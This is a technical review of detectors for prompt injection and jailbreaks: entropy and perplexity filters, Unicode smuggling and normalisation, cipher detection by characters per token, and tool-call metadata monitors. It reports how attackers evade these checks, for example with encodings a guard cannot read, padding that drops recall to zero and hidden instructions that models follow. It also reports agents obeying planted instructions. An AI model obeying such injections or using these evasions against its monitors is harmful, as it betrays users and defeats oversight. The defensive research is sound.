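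Prompt length may explain part of the result. The suffix makes an attack prompt longer, which gives the running sum more chances to grow. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tried k = −0.5, which adds half a point at every token and so directly raises the sum for longer prompts. This setting gave the best F1 on all six models. The location of the alarms is also consistent with a length effect, since a plain token counter would tend to go off near the end of a prompt, where the suffix is. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the median running sum climbs once the suffix starts, fastest for GCG. But the comparison doesn't include a filter based on length alone, so it can't show how much length contributes.

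### Attack families left out of the tuning

The detector has no trained parameters, but someone still has to set its threshold. In an appendix, Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out one attack family at a time, tuned the threshold on the rest, and tested on the omitted family. With k = 0, the detector's average F1 was 0.45 to 0.49, depending on how many families they included. The best windowed filter scored 0.47 to 0.51, so the entropy detector no longer led.

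The drop in F1 from about 0.8 overstates how much worse detection gets, because F1 falls when attacks are rarer. Each of these tests sets a single family, usually of 200 attacks, against the harmless prompts. A detector with 84% recall and a 22% false-positive rate would score 0.82 on the balanced set but about 0.57 on 200 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts. The drop is probably due mostly to this change in proportions and otherwise to thresholds that transfer poorly. The comparison also favored windowed perplexity, because the researchers picked its best window for each held-out family after seeing the results. Even so, a tie is a weak result for a method meant to catch fluent attacks that perplexity misses.

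### Accumulation matters more than entropy

To find out where the improvement came from, Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested entropy and surprisal on Llama-2-7B. They tried each signal with two detection methods, one that accumulated it with the running sum and one that looked for its highest value at any single token.

| Signal | F1, single token | F1, running sum |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.699 | 0.818 |
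| Surprisal | 0.734 | 0.874 |

Accumulation raised F1 by 0.12 for entropy and 0.14 for surprisal, but entropy scored lower than surprisal with or without it. The best detector in the experiment was therefore a running sum of surprisal, the same quantity that a perplexity filter averages. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because, they argue, it has a natural baseline in the system prompt and surprisal does not. This reason is puzzling, since the model also assigns a surprisal to every token of the system prompt. The experiment covered only one model, so the two signals could rank differently on others.

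Accumulating scores makes a small, sustained shift easier to detect. Suppose a suffix raises each token's score by 0.5, and the scores fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 1. The shift is too small to distinguish from noise at any one token, but over 36 tokens it raises the sum by 18, while the sum's standard deviation grows only to 6. A 36-token window would work equally well if it lined up with the suffix, but a running sum can be used without knowing in advance where the suffix starts or how long it is.

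The same running sum also works with signals that depend on meaning. *SafeDream* (2026) applies it to the risk scores of successive turns in a conversation, to catch attacks in which each turn looks only slightly suspicious.

### Retrieved text, rewritten requests and adaptive attackers

All the attacks in these tests were suffixes added to a user's message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave to future work attacks placed at the start of a prompt and indirect prompt injections, which usually sit somewhere inside a web page or email. They also did not test requests that a person or model had rewritten to be more persuasive. Such a request may have no shift to detect, because there may be no point where ordinary text ends and an attack begins.

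Retrieved text is likely to be harder for this detector. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) plotted token entropy across agents' records and found that search results and web pages kept it high throughout. If the baseline comes from a tidy system prompt, such a page could set off the alarm even when it contains no attack. With the slack k set to 0, the running sum also grows with length. If harmless scores are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the sum would average about 8 after 100 tokens and about 80 after 10,000, so a threshold that suits short prompts would flag most long documents. A positive slack prevents this growth, but k = 0.5 lowered the detector's F1, which fell below that of windowed perplexity on both Vicuna models.

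The models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and dated from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may produce quite different entropies on the same text.

The appendices contain no test in which an attacker tried to evade the entropy detector. Some of the GCG suffixes were optimised to evade a different defence, LLaMA Guard, which is a classifier that reads content. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers may try to build suffixes that keep the entropy shift small. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute the entropy of any candidate text, just as Jain and colleagues' optimiser could compute perplexity. In work on related defences, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that attackers who knew the defence could push the recall of existing detectors based on a model's internal signals close to zero (*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold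 Trajectory Kinetics*).

A gate can also measure entropy in what the agent writes. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, planted instructions in the data that simulated banking agents read. The agents' output had higher entropy in hijacked runs than in normal ones. However, this difference emerged only as the task went on, and the agents usually obeyed the planted instruction almost at once. A gate that waited for the entropy to rise would often act after the harmful transfer.

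### Entropy in a model's inner layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often around 30, and ordinary next-token entropy comes from the last one. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) also measured entropy at inner layers. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an inner layer's state to get a provisional guess at the next token. They tested whether the entropy of these guesses tended to rise or fall over the course of a prompt.

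Their best measure was the share of steps at which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts. Measured about two thirds of the way through the layers, it separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.759 on Gemma-7b. The typical direction was down on Llama and Qwen but up on Gemma, so a defender has to establish it for each model. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's detector detects only rises in entropy.

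Despite its title, the study used plain harmful requests from standard benchmarks, with no jailbreak wrapped around them. It is also doubtful that the inner layers add much. In the appendix, simple average entropy at the last layer probed reached 0.91 on Llama and 0.92 on Qwen. On Llama, even the highest entropy at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, reached 0.93. This suggests the harmful and harmless sets differed in some superficial way, perhaps in length. Nikolenko and colleagues leave comparisons with length and perplexity, and tests with adaptive attacks, to future work.

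The signal failed when the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones. JailbreakBench includes harmless prompts on sensitive topics, such as a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief. Against these, the average AUROC fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma, so the harmless prompts usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful ones.

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, found a similar weakness in attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. Attention entropy separated harmful requests from school mathematics problems almost perfectly at well-chosen layers, but it was near or below chance at many layers when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions.

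Attention entropy did better in a test of monitoring while a model wrote its answer. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless training prompts, attention entropy identified 75% of jailbreak prompts within 32 steps, while next-token entropy identified 16%. The harmless prompts were on sensitive topics, and attention entropy flagged about 5% of the held-out ones. A version that accumulated deviations from each prompt's own baseline identified more jailbreak prompts by the fourth step (65% against 46%), but only slightly more by the end (77% against 75%). Dang and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks either.

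### Whether inner-layer entropy is meaning-blind

Entropy is derived from a model's inner state, which holds a great deal of information about what a text means, but it discards nearly all of that information. It measures how evenly the probabilities are spread across tokens, regardless of which tokens they belong to, so swapping the probabilities of any two tokens would leave it unchanged. A classifier trained on the same inner state would be a content-reading monitor, because it could learn which internal patterns go with which subjects.

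For gating purposes, inner-layer entropy is therefore still meaning-blind, although meaning can influence it indirectly. The JailbreakBench result supports this. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that their signal follows a prompt's structure and not its harmfulness. A monitor that measured meaning should have easily distinguished a crime story from a request for help with a crime.

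## Character and encoding checks on inputs

Character and encoding checks examine the symbols in a text without interpreting its meaning. They can catch instructions hidden in invisible characters, look-alike letters or ciphers, because these disguises produce patterns that are rare in ordinary text, but they miss instructions written in plain words.

### Text that people or filters do not see

The Unicode standard assigns each character a number called a code point. Two strings can look identical on a screen but contain different code points, because some characters, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a", look the same in most fonts. A filter that searches for a suspicious word will miss it if one letter comes from another alphabet, but a language model may still treat it as the same word.

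Other code points display nothing. They include zero-width characters, which can control how neighbouring letters join, and Unicode's block of "tag" characters, originally meant for marking the language of a text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file, and found that 130 had no visible effect, though some might show up in other programs. An attacker can use such characters to hide an instruction in an email, so that the agent receives the instruction but the user doesn't see it.

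Enciphered or encoded text is visible but hard to read. Base64, for example, turns any data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. It has many legitimate uses, including email attachments, and some language models can decode it.

### An experiment with invisible instructions

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models follow instructions that people can't see. The test prompts paired a trivia question with a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Graves encoded the instruction in either zero-width characters or tag characters and collected 8,308 outputs from five models, including some for control questions with nothing hidden. In some runs the models could execute Python code. Compliance is the share of prompts with a hidden instruction for which the model gave only the hidden answer.

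| Model | Compliance without code tool | Compliance with code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

The tool made such a difference because a model could write a short program to decode the characters. This matters for agents because they often have such a tool.

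However, these averages overstate the risk from an ordinary web page or email. In three of the four conditions, the system prompt contained a hint, which ranged from naming the characters to giving the full decoding rules. Without a hint, compliance was at most 1.1% without the tool and 0% to 11% with it. With a hint and the tool, it reached 98% to 100% in the worst cases. Someone who can only plant text in a document can't add a hint to the system prompt, although Graves points out that some attackers can influence other parts of the context, such as tool descriptions.

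A check also has to cover more than one kind of invisible character, because models differ in which kinds they follow. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions but almost none of those written in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed all the tag instructions and 48% to 68% of the zero-width ones. All five models have since been superseded, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

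### Normalising and removing characters

Unicode normalisation converts different ways of writing the same character into one standard form. The mildest common version, NFC, merges a letter and a separate accent into a single accented letter. A stronger version, NFKC, also replaces stylistic variants, such as extra-wide letters, with ordinary ones.

NFKC is weak against look-alikes from other scripts. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied watermarks made of look-alike and invisible characters in text from 40 language varieties. NFKC removed 96% of the stylistic variants but kept 93% of the look-alikes from other scripts, because a Cyrillic "a" is a separate letter and not a variant of the Latin one. It also left the zero-width characters in place.

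Unicode has two further defences against look-alike characters. Mixed-script detection flags words that combine alphabets, and skeleton mapping converts known look-alikes to a shared form. Nemecek and colleagues combined skeleton mapping with removing invisible characters and converting stylistic variants and unusual spaces to standard forms, which made the watermark undetectable in every language. An attacker might still find look-alikes missing from Unicode's hand-compiled list, which is sparse for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indic scripts.

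Coverage also matters a lot against attacks. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) compared a narrow clean-up program, which removed zero-width spaces and replaced Cyrillic look-alikes, with a broader one that also handled Greek look-alikes and many more invisible characters. On one model, the measured effect of Unicode tricks fell from 34.9 to 23.7 with the narrow program and to 1.5 with the broad one. The broad program was designed with the tested attacks in mind, so it would probably do worse against new tricks. It also didn't reduce the effect of a separate group of attacks, obfuscated injections, which stayed at 15.5.

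Normalisation can also help a monitor that reads content. *Baszta* (2026) reports that its Polish safety classifier changed 5.5% of its predictions when look-alike letters replaced ordinary ones, and that converting the letters back reduced this to zero. When digits and symbols replaced letters, the same clean-up reduced the share of changed predictions from 7.1% to 2.4%.

These checks add little processing time. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), which tested injections in web content, normalisation added less than 0.5%. It was also the weakest of the defences compared, and adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones against every defence.

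Deleting tag characters in a single pass can create new ones. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes a common Java function with this problem. Java stores each tag character in two parts, so deleting one can join stray parts on either side of it into another. AWS recommends repeating the removal until the text stops changing.

### What blunt removal breaks

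Many invisible characters are necessary for text to display correctly. In several Indic scripts, zero-width joiners and non-joiners control whether letters combine, so deleting them can change how a word looks or misspell it. Emoji use joiners to combine several symbols into one picture, such as a family, and without them the symbols appear separately. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales use tag characters, and AWS warns that removing these leaves a plain black flag.

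In 22 of the 40 language varieties that Nemecek and colleagues studied, ordinary text already contained some of the invisible characters that their watermark inserts, though this made a practical difference to the watermark only in Khmer. A filter that flagged every invisible character would still burden speakers of some languages far more than English speakers. It could also flag harmless English text, such as long answers from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, which were found in 2025 to contain unusual narrow spaces. OpenAI described the spaces as a side effect of training.

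*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, uses a blunt filter that removes zero-width joiners and non-joiners along with other invisible characters. The framework also inserts a zero-width character before certain code markers, so a second gate that flagged all invisible characters would flag the framework's own output.

Normalisation can also damage text. NFKC turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so 10² becomes 102. Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike with a Latin letter would corrupt ordinary Russian, so the narrow program in *Antares-Smaug* replaces them only inside Latin-script words. Graves likewise recommends targeting the patterns that hidden messages use rather than whole categories of characters. For example, a single joiner between two Hindi letters is normal, but a run of 50 in an English sentence is not.

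### Comparing raw and normalised text

A gate can avoid some of this damage by normalising a copy of the input and raising an alert if the copy differs from the original. Normalisation typically leaves ordinary English sentences unchanged, and the comparison detects hidden characters as long as normalisation removes or replaces them. The gate still needs exceptions for legitimate joiners, emoji and mathematical symbols.

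If a monitor reads a cleaned copy of the input and finds nothing wrong, but the agent receives the original, any instruction hidden in the original still reaches the agent. The gate therefore has to block the original or pass on only the cleaned copy.

### Characters per token

Enciphered or encoded text usually consists of ordinary visible characters, so normalisation does not change it. One way to detect it is to count characters per token. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) tested this method on a large set of prompts.

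The method relies on how tokenizers split text. A typical tokenizer learns its vocabulary by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in its training text. Common words end up as single tokens, but ciphered words are too rare for that, so the tokenizer splits them into short pieces.

The sentence "Please send the weekly report today" has 35 characters, including spaces. If each word is one token, with the space attached, the sentence has six tokens, or about 5.8 characters per token. Scrambling the letters within each word keeps the length the same, but "weekly" might become "ekwyel", which the tokenizer might split into "ek", "wy" and "el". If the whole scrambled sentence takes 16 tokens, the ratio falls to about 2.2. A gate that flags inputs below 2.8 characters per token would pass the original sentence and flag the scrambled one.

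In one example from the study, a 613-character passage took 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after a simple letter-substitution cipher. The number of characters per token fell from 4.8 to 2.1.

Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public data sets and disguised each one in five ways: Base64, binary code, a substitution cipher, reversed text, and digits in place of letters. They tested the tokenizers of four model families. The best thresholds, between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, classified 99.7% to 99.9% of all prompts correctly. The method worked on texts as short as about three tokens and separated plain from disguised prompts more clearly than perplexity did.

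The study does not report a false-positive rate, but its accuracy figures allow an estimate. It tested each disguise against the same plain prompts, in equal numbers. For each tokenizer, accuracy was identical for four of the five disguises, which suggests that nearly all the errors were false alarms. An accuracy of 99.6% would then mean a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. Across the four tokenizers, the estimate ranges from 0.4% to 1.2%. At 0.8%, if one prompt in 1,000 were disguised, only about one alert in nine would be real.

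As with perplexity, the rate would probably be higher for an agent, because code, access keys and long web addresses also break into short tokens. The test prompts were mostly ordinary English requests.

Plain text in Chinese and Arabic also has low ratios, so the method misclassifies it as disguised English. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest using GPT-2's older tokenizer to recognise such scripts first, but they did not test disguised text in those languages. For short ciphered passages inside ordinary text, they propose a sliding window like the one in windowed perplexity, but they give no error rates for it.

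### Guards that cannot read what the agent can

Ignoring meaning is an advantage when text is encoded. A character check can flag a message that neither it nor a content-reading monitor can decode, because the check only tests whether the text looks abnormal. The monitor has to recognise an instruction before it can flag it.

BrowseSafe, an open model from the AI company Perplexity, is a content-reading guard for browser agents. In *Red Teaming BrowseSafe*, Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa (2025) hid malicious prompts in web code using various encodings and formats. BrowseSafe marked 36% of these attempts as safe. Underhill (2026) reports in *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* that the model missed prompts in Base32 (a relative of Base64), Pig Latin and the NATO phonetic alphabet, but consistently caught hexadecimal code. BrowseSafe classifies the raw text without decoding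 it.

The testers work for Lasso, which sells AI security products, and the 36% depends on the mix of attacks they chose. They tested the guard alone, with no agent behind it, so the results don't show whether an agent would have decoded and obeyed the instructions that got through. Perplexity also intended BrowseSafe as one of several layers. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* explains that a stronger model takes over when the classifier is uncertain. This fallback might not have helped here, because Underhill reports that BrowseSafe was often highly confident when it wrongly marked prompts as safe.

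Guards differ in which encodings they recognise. Lasso also tested AprielGuard, which let 42.2% of attacks through but did very well on several basic encodings.

Agents also differ in whether they can decode encoded text and whether they act on it. In 2025, *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, by Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues, tested 14 models with harmful requests in Base64. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decoded the requests and refused them, Grok 3 complied with most, and some small open models couldn't decode them at all. An encoded request is dangerous when the agent can decode it and will act on it, but the guard checking the agent's inputs can't decode it.

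Zychlinski and Kainan did not test Base32 or the NATO alphabet. A characters-per-token check would probably catch Base32, because tokenizers split its random-looking text into short tokens. It would probably miss the NATO alphabet, which spells out each letter with a word such as "Bravo" or "Hotel", because most of those words are common and have normal token lengths.

Another option is to decode the text before the monitor reads it. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), an input scanner caught look-alike characters, zero-width characters and extra-wide letters, but missed Base64 and the percent codes used in web addresses because it had no decoding step. Attackers can nest encodings, so a decoder may have to run repeatedly. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, recommends treating decoded text as untrusted until another check has reclassified it.

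### Detecting a carrier and removing it

Detecting a disguise leaves the text intact and can alert someone to an attack, but it requires a threshold or a list of exceptions. Removing the disguise can be done on every input without deciding whether an attack is present, but it can damage harmless text. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), which studies secret messages in model outputs, compares cleaning every text with cleaning only those that a detector flags. Cleaning only flagged texts leaves more harmless ones unchanged but lets through any message the detector misses.

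Cleaning an input doesn't always remove a disguised instruction. Deleting invisible characters removes an instruction written in them, but replacing look-alike letters or decoding Base64 leaves the instruction in plain words. Only a monitor that reads the content can then judge it.

Attackers can also write in plain words from the start, and most seem to. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*BrowseSafe++*, 2026) assembled 38,675 web pages with injections, about five in six of them from real websites. They labelled 37,095 of the injections as explicitly worded and only 17 as disguised by encoding. The true share of encoded attacks may be higher, because the researchers found candidate pages with a classifier and a list of text patterns, both of which could miss encoded instructions. They also kept only injections that appeared in all four versions of a page, including a screenshot, which would exclude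 invisible text.

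## Tool-call metadata as a sign of a hijacked agent

Tool-call metadata shows which tools an agent called, in what order and how often, and how long the arguments and results were, but none of the text. A hijacked agent has to act through its tools, so its calls may look unusual even when the planted instruction reads like an ordinary email. In tests, detectors that use only metadata did fairly well against hijacks that add calls to a session, but poorly against attacks that change only what the calls contain. On a benchmark they weren't trained on, they did no better than guessing.

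### What the record shows

Suppose a user asks for a summary of five new emails, and one of the emails tells the agent to forward a contract to an outsider. The metadata would show one call that lists the inbox, five that read emails and one that forwards an email. The last call is odd for a summary, but the metadata would look the same if the user had asked the agent to find the contract and forward it to a lawyer. Metadata can show that a session is unusual for this agent, but not whether the user authorised the forwarding, because it doesn't include the text of the user's request.

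Some patterns in tool calls are still informative. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) used a language model to write 12,536 agent sessions, many with planted instructions. These instructions arrived through tools that read something, such as a web page or an email, and the hijacked steps mostly called tools that send, run or change something.

Abbasi and colleagues reduced each session to ten measurements that don't identify particular tools. Eight of them are the number of calls, the number of different tools, the ratio between the two, the number of immediate repeats, the average and maximum number of arguments, and the average and maximum length of the results. The other two are the number and share of calls whose tool name contains one of 14 words, such as "send" or "delete". This word list rarely flags a harmless tool, but it misses more than half of the tools that change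 something.

A detector can also use a hash of the arguments, as *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* does. A hash is a number computed from a text so that identical texts get the same number but even slightly different texts get unrelated ones. The detector can use it to recognise an argument that has appeared before, but not to infer anything about what a new one means.

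### Counts, sequences and templates

The simplest detectors apply logistic regression to the counts. Each measurement xᵢ gets a weight wᵢ, and the estimated probability of an attack is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

Training on labelled sessions sets the weights and the constant b. If b were −3 and each forwarded email added 2, a session with one forwarded email would score 0.27 and a session with two would score 0.73. The order of the calls doesn't affect the score, so reading a web page and then making a payment scores the same as making the payment first.

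A sequence model takes the order of calls into account. Abbasi and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network that processes the calls one at a time and updates a list of 64 numbers after each. It can learn that a payment is more suspicious right after the agent opens a web page.

Count-based detectors and sequence models both learn from examples of attacks. A detector can instead build a template of normal behaviour from harmless sessions alone and flag whatever departs from it. However, a user's unusual request may depart from the template as much as an attack does.

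### Attacks that change only what a call contains

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* gives the strongest evidence against using metadata as a sign of hijacking. Its main data set, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions across 80 tasks, such as managing files and calendars. The attacker changed a call's arguments, its result, or both. For example, the attacker might replace one file path with another or falsify a safety check's result. The agent could then call the same tools in the same order as in a harmless session.

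The study used a graph neural network that links each tool call to its neighbours and to later calls that reuse its output. On tasks absent from training, the network reached an AUROC of 0.640 with metadata (tool names, argument hashes and result lengths) and 0.917 with embeddings of the arguments and results. The 0.640 is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 0.106, so the metadata version may be little better than guessing.

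Detection from metadata scored much higher when the same tasks appeared in training and testing. When the sessions were split at random, a variant of the network scored 0.898 from metadata, compared with 0.640 on new tasks. The score from content rose less, from 0.891 to 0.992. Each task has characteristic tools, so the detector could learn which tasks tended to involve attacks. The hash may also have let it recognise altered arguments it had already seen. A company whose agent repeats the same few jobs does face familiar tasks, but the attacks may still be new.

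The embedding-based content detector also missed many attacks that changed only arguments. In one run, it caught 36.8% of them, compared with 86.9% of attacks that changed both arguments and results. The 36.8% figure is based on 57 attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 50%. The weakness makes sense because two file paths can have nearly the same embedding, and which one is right depends on what the user asked for.

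Knowing the order of the calls added little to detection beyond what their text provided. An ordinary tree-based classifier reached 0.975 using only the average and maximum of the embeddings, which carry no information about order. On ATBench, a second data set with subtler attacks and typically two or three calls per session, no content detector scored above 0.784.

The comparison may also overstate how well content reveals attacks. All the attacked sessions came from one model, while the harmless ones came from eight. The study checked that metadata could not identify that model's sessions, but the embeddings may have picked up its writing style.

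### Hijacks that add calls

Metadata did far better in Abbasi and colleagues' tests on AgentDrift, where the planted instruction changes the tool calls by making the agent take extra or different actions. The table compares the metadata detectors with the language-model monitor AlignmentCheck and with a classifier trained on the words in the record. The trained detectors used a threshold set to flag 80% of the attacks in training, and AlignmentCheck used its own decision rule.

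| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% of sessions are attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten measurements, logistic regression | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Measurements and tool counts, logistic regression | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Measurements and call sequence, GRU | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
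| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| Word frequencies, logistic regression | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 77% |

The GRU outranked both versions of AlignmentCheck without access to the request, the arguments or the results. It would raise 58 alerts per 1,000 sessions, of which about 14 would be real. That many false alerts might be tolerable when analysts review finished sessions, but not when a gate stops the agent at every alert.

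However, the GRU had an advantage because it trained on 8,775 sessions from the same generator as the test sessions, while AlignmentCheck trained on none. The generator also put the planted instruction at a predictable step. It came at the third step in 2,850 of the 3,136 full hijacks, where the agent serves the attacker from the injection onwards, and at the second step in nearly all other sessions with a planted instruction. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that a model could learn these positions.

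Precision also depended on the kind of harmless sessions in the data. AgentDrift includes some harmless sessions whose legitimate content resembles an attack, such as an urgent request from the company's own auditors. The detector with tool counts flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

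Short hijacks are much harder to catch than long ones. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a simple detector that used six measurements, including the number of steps, recipients outside the user's organisation, and matches with a list of suspicious phrases. It caught 88.0% of full hijacks, but only 23.1% of delayed hijacks, which have a single hijacked step among normal ones, and 8.2% of partial hijacks, in which the agent takes one or two hijacked steps and then returns to its task. It also flagged 10.5% of ordinary harmless sessions, a slightly higher rate than for partial hijacks.

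The same dilution weakens perplexity over a long text. An attacker who wants one document needs only one tool call, and the agent can finish the user's task normally afterwards.

### When the agent gets new tools

A detector that learned from tool names may have trouble with tools it has never seen. Abbasi and colleagues measure this with tool coverage:

κ = (test calls to tools seen in training) / (all test calls)

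If an agent makes ten calls and four are to a newly installed calendar tool, coverage is 60%. To see how coverage affects detection, the researchers trained detectors with all the tool names, then hid a growing share of the names.

At full coverage, adding tool counts to the ten measurements raised the AUROC from 0.830 to 0.879. At 48% coverage, when about half the calls were to new tools, the benefit had gone. At zero coverage, the detector with tool counts scored 0.787, worse than the measurements alone. The GRU fell furthest, from 0.936, the best score of any metadata detector at full coverage, to 0.674, the worst at zero coverage.

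False alarms rose as well. With no familiar tools, the detector with tool counts flagged 65.7% of harmless sessions and the GRU flagged 73.7%.

The cause was mostly technical. A session with only unknown tools has a count of zero for every known tool, a pattern that did not occur in training. In tests that held out a whole domain, such as banking or email, this pattern alone multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by about five to seven, whatever the agent had done. The GRU represented every unknown tool with the same special symbol, which was absent from its training.

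Randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with the symbol during training largely solved the problem. The GRU's AUROC at zero coverage rose to 0.794, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. Its performance at full coverage did not drop. When every tool was new, the ten measurements alone still did better.

Whether tasks share tools helps explain why new tasks hurt metadata detection in RAS-Eval but not in AgentDrift. In AgentDrift, all tasks in a domain share the same tools, so a new task brings no new tools. A detector based on tool counts alone scored 0.788 on new tasks and 0.777 on the standard test. In RAS-Eval, different tasks use different tools, and metadata detection dropped sharply on new tasks.

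Thresholds can fail even when a detector handles new tools well. Abbasi and colleagues also tested a detector that uses embeddings of each step, so an unfamiliar tool name is placed near similar familiar ones. It still ranked sessions well in domains it had not trained on, with AUROCs of at least 0.904. But at its original threshold, recall fell from 79.6% to 34.5% in banking, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6% on web tasks.

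### What the detectors learned from each benchmark

When all the tools were unfamiliar, most of the remaining signal came from the length of tool results. Average length had the largest weight of the ten measurements, and shorter results counted as more suspicious. The two length measurements alone came within 0.053 AUROC of all ten. Even the harmless steps of attacked sessions had short results, which suggests that the short results came from how the sessions were generated rather than from the hijacks.

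The attacker can also change this cue. The 1,200 characters of padding that nearly disabled the detector that uses tool counts also cut the GRU's recall from 68.2% to zero. Recall for the embedding detector, which also reads the text, fell from 79.6% to 53.1%.

Abbasi and colleagues then applied the detectors to AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models. They used 2,294 runs in which the attacker achieved their goal and 392 with no attack. Only 7.5% of the calls were to tools that also appear in AgentDrift. As a control, they trained the same types of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on other tasks. The table gives AUROCs on AgentDojo.

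| What the detector uses | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Ten measurements | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Measurements and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Measurements and call sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embeddings of each step | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequencies | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did measurably better than guessing. That includes the word-frequency classifier, which had been almost perfect on AgentDrift and had access to all the text.

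The classifier had learned artifacts of how the benchmark was made. In AgentDrift, the string "2026" occurs in 74% of ordinary harmless training sessions but under 5% of attacked ones. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report that 28.9% of the planted instructions use addresses at the same invented audit company. They also found that the user's name and other details often revealed the type of session. Looking up the same user in the training data was enough to classify 86% of test sessions correctly. But hiding names or removing digits barely affected the word classifier, so it must have used many other such clues.

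In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the compromised runs and in none of the harmless ones, and a rule that searches for them has an AUROC of 0.998. The same phrases appear in 94.7% of the runs where the attack failed, so finding one shows that someone planted an instruction, but not that the agent obeyed it. An attacker could also evade the rule by using different words.

AlignmentCheck was the exception, reaching 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama and 0.934 with Claude without training on either benchmark. It reads less text than the word classifier because it never receives tool results, but it compares each action with the user's request. That comparison may be why it transferred, though the study can't prove it. Meta, which developed AlignmentCheck, had evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo, so the scores may be somewhat optimistic.

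Good ranking did not prevent false alarms. With Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of compromised runs and 17.3% of harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 9.6%, or about nine false alerts for each real one. With Claude, its precision would be 32.0% on AgentDojo but 5.4% on AgentDrift.

The results of 0.640 and 0.917 on RAS-Eval therefore don't show that access to text makes a detector better in general. Text gives a trained classifier more to learn from, including more clues that happen to separate the classes in one data set. The failed transfer is also limited evidence, because the two benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks and session origins, and Abbasi and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered most.

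### Templates of normal behaviour

A template should work best for an agent with a narrow, repetitive job. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built templates for two such agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that handles purchase requests. Their method sorts tools into levels by the order in which normal sessions call them. The hospital agent looks up symptoms, analyses them, and then consults one or more departments. Departments share a level, so the agent may consult them in any order.

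The method then splits each session into short paths through the levels. A session that visits orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two paths, each with the same first two steps and one of the departments. A new session fails the structural check if it contains a path that never occurred in normal sessions. For example, a session would fail if the agent consulted a department before looking up any symptoms.

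A second check reads the content of sessions that pass the structural check. A language model has summarised normal sessions into rules, such as which symptoms lead to orthopaedics, and the system checks whether the new session fits them. This catches a session in which a patient with foot pain is sent to an ear, nose and throat clinic through a normal series of calls.

With the model DeepSeek-V3, the full system caught 141 of 150 hospital sessions with unfamiliar sequences and 148 of 150 with familiar sequences but wrong contents. The structural check should catch none of the second group, because those sequences also occur in normal sessions. The published figures imply about 10 false alarms in 300 normal sessions. At that rate, if 2% of sessions were abnormal, about 37% of alerts would be real.

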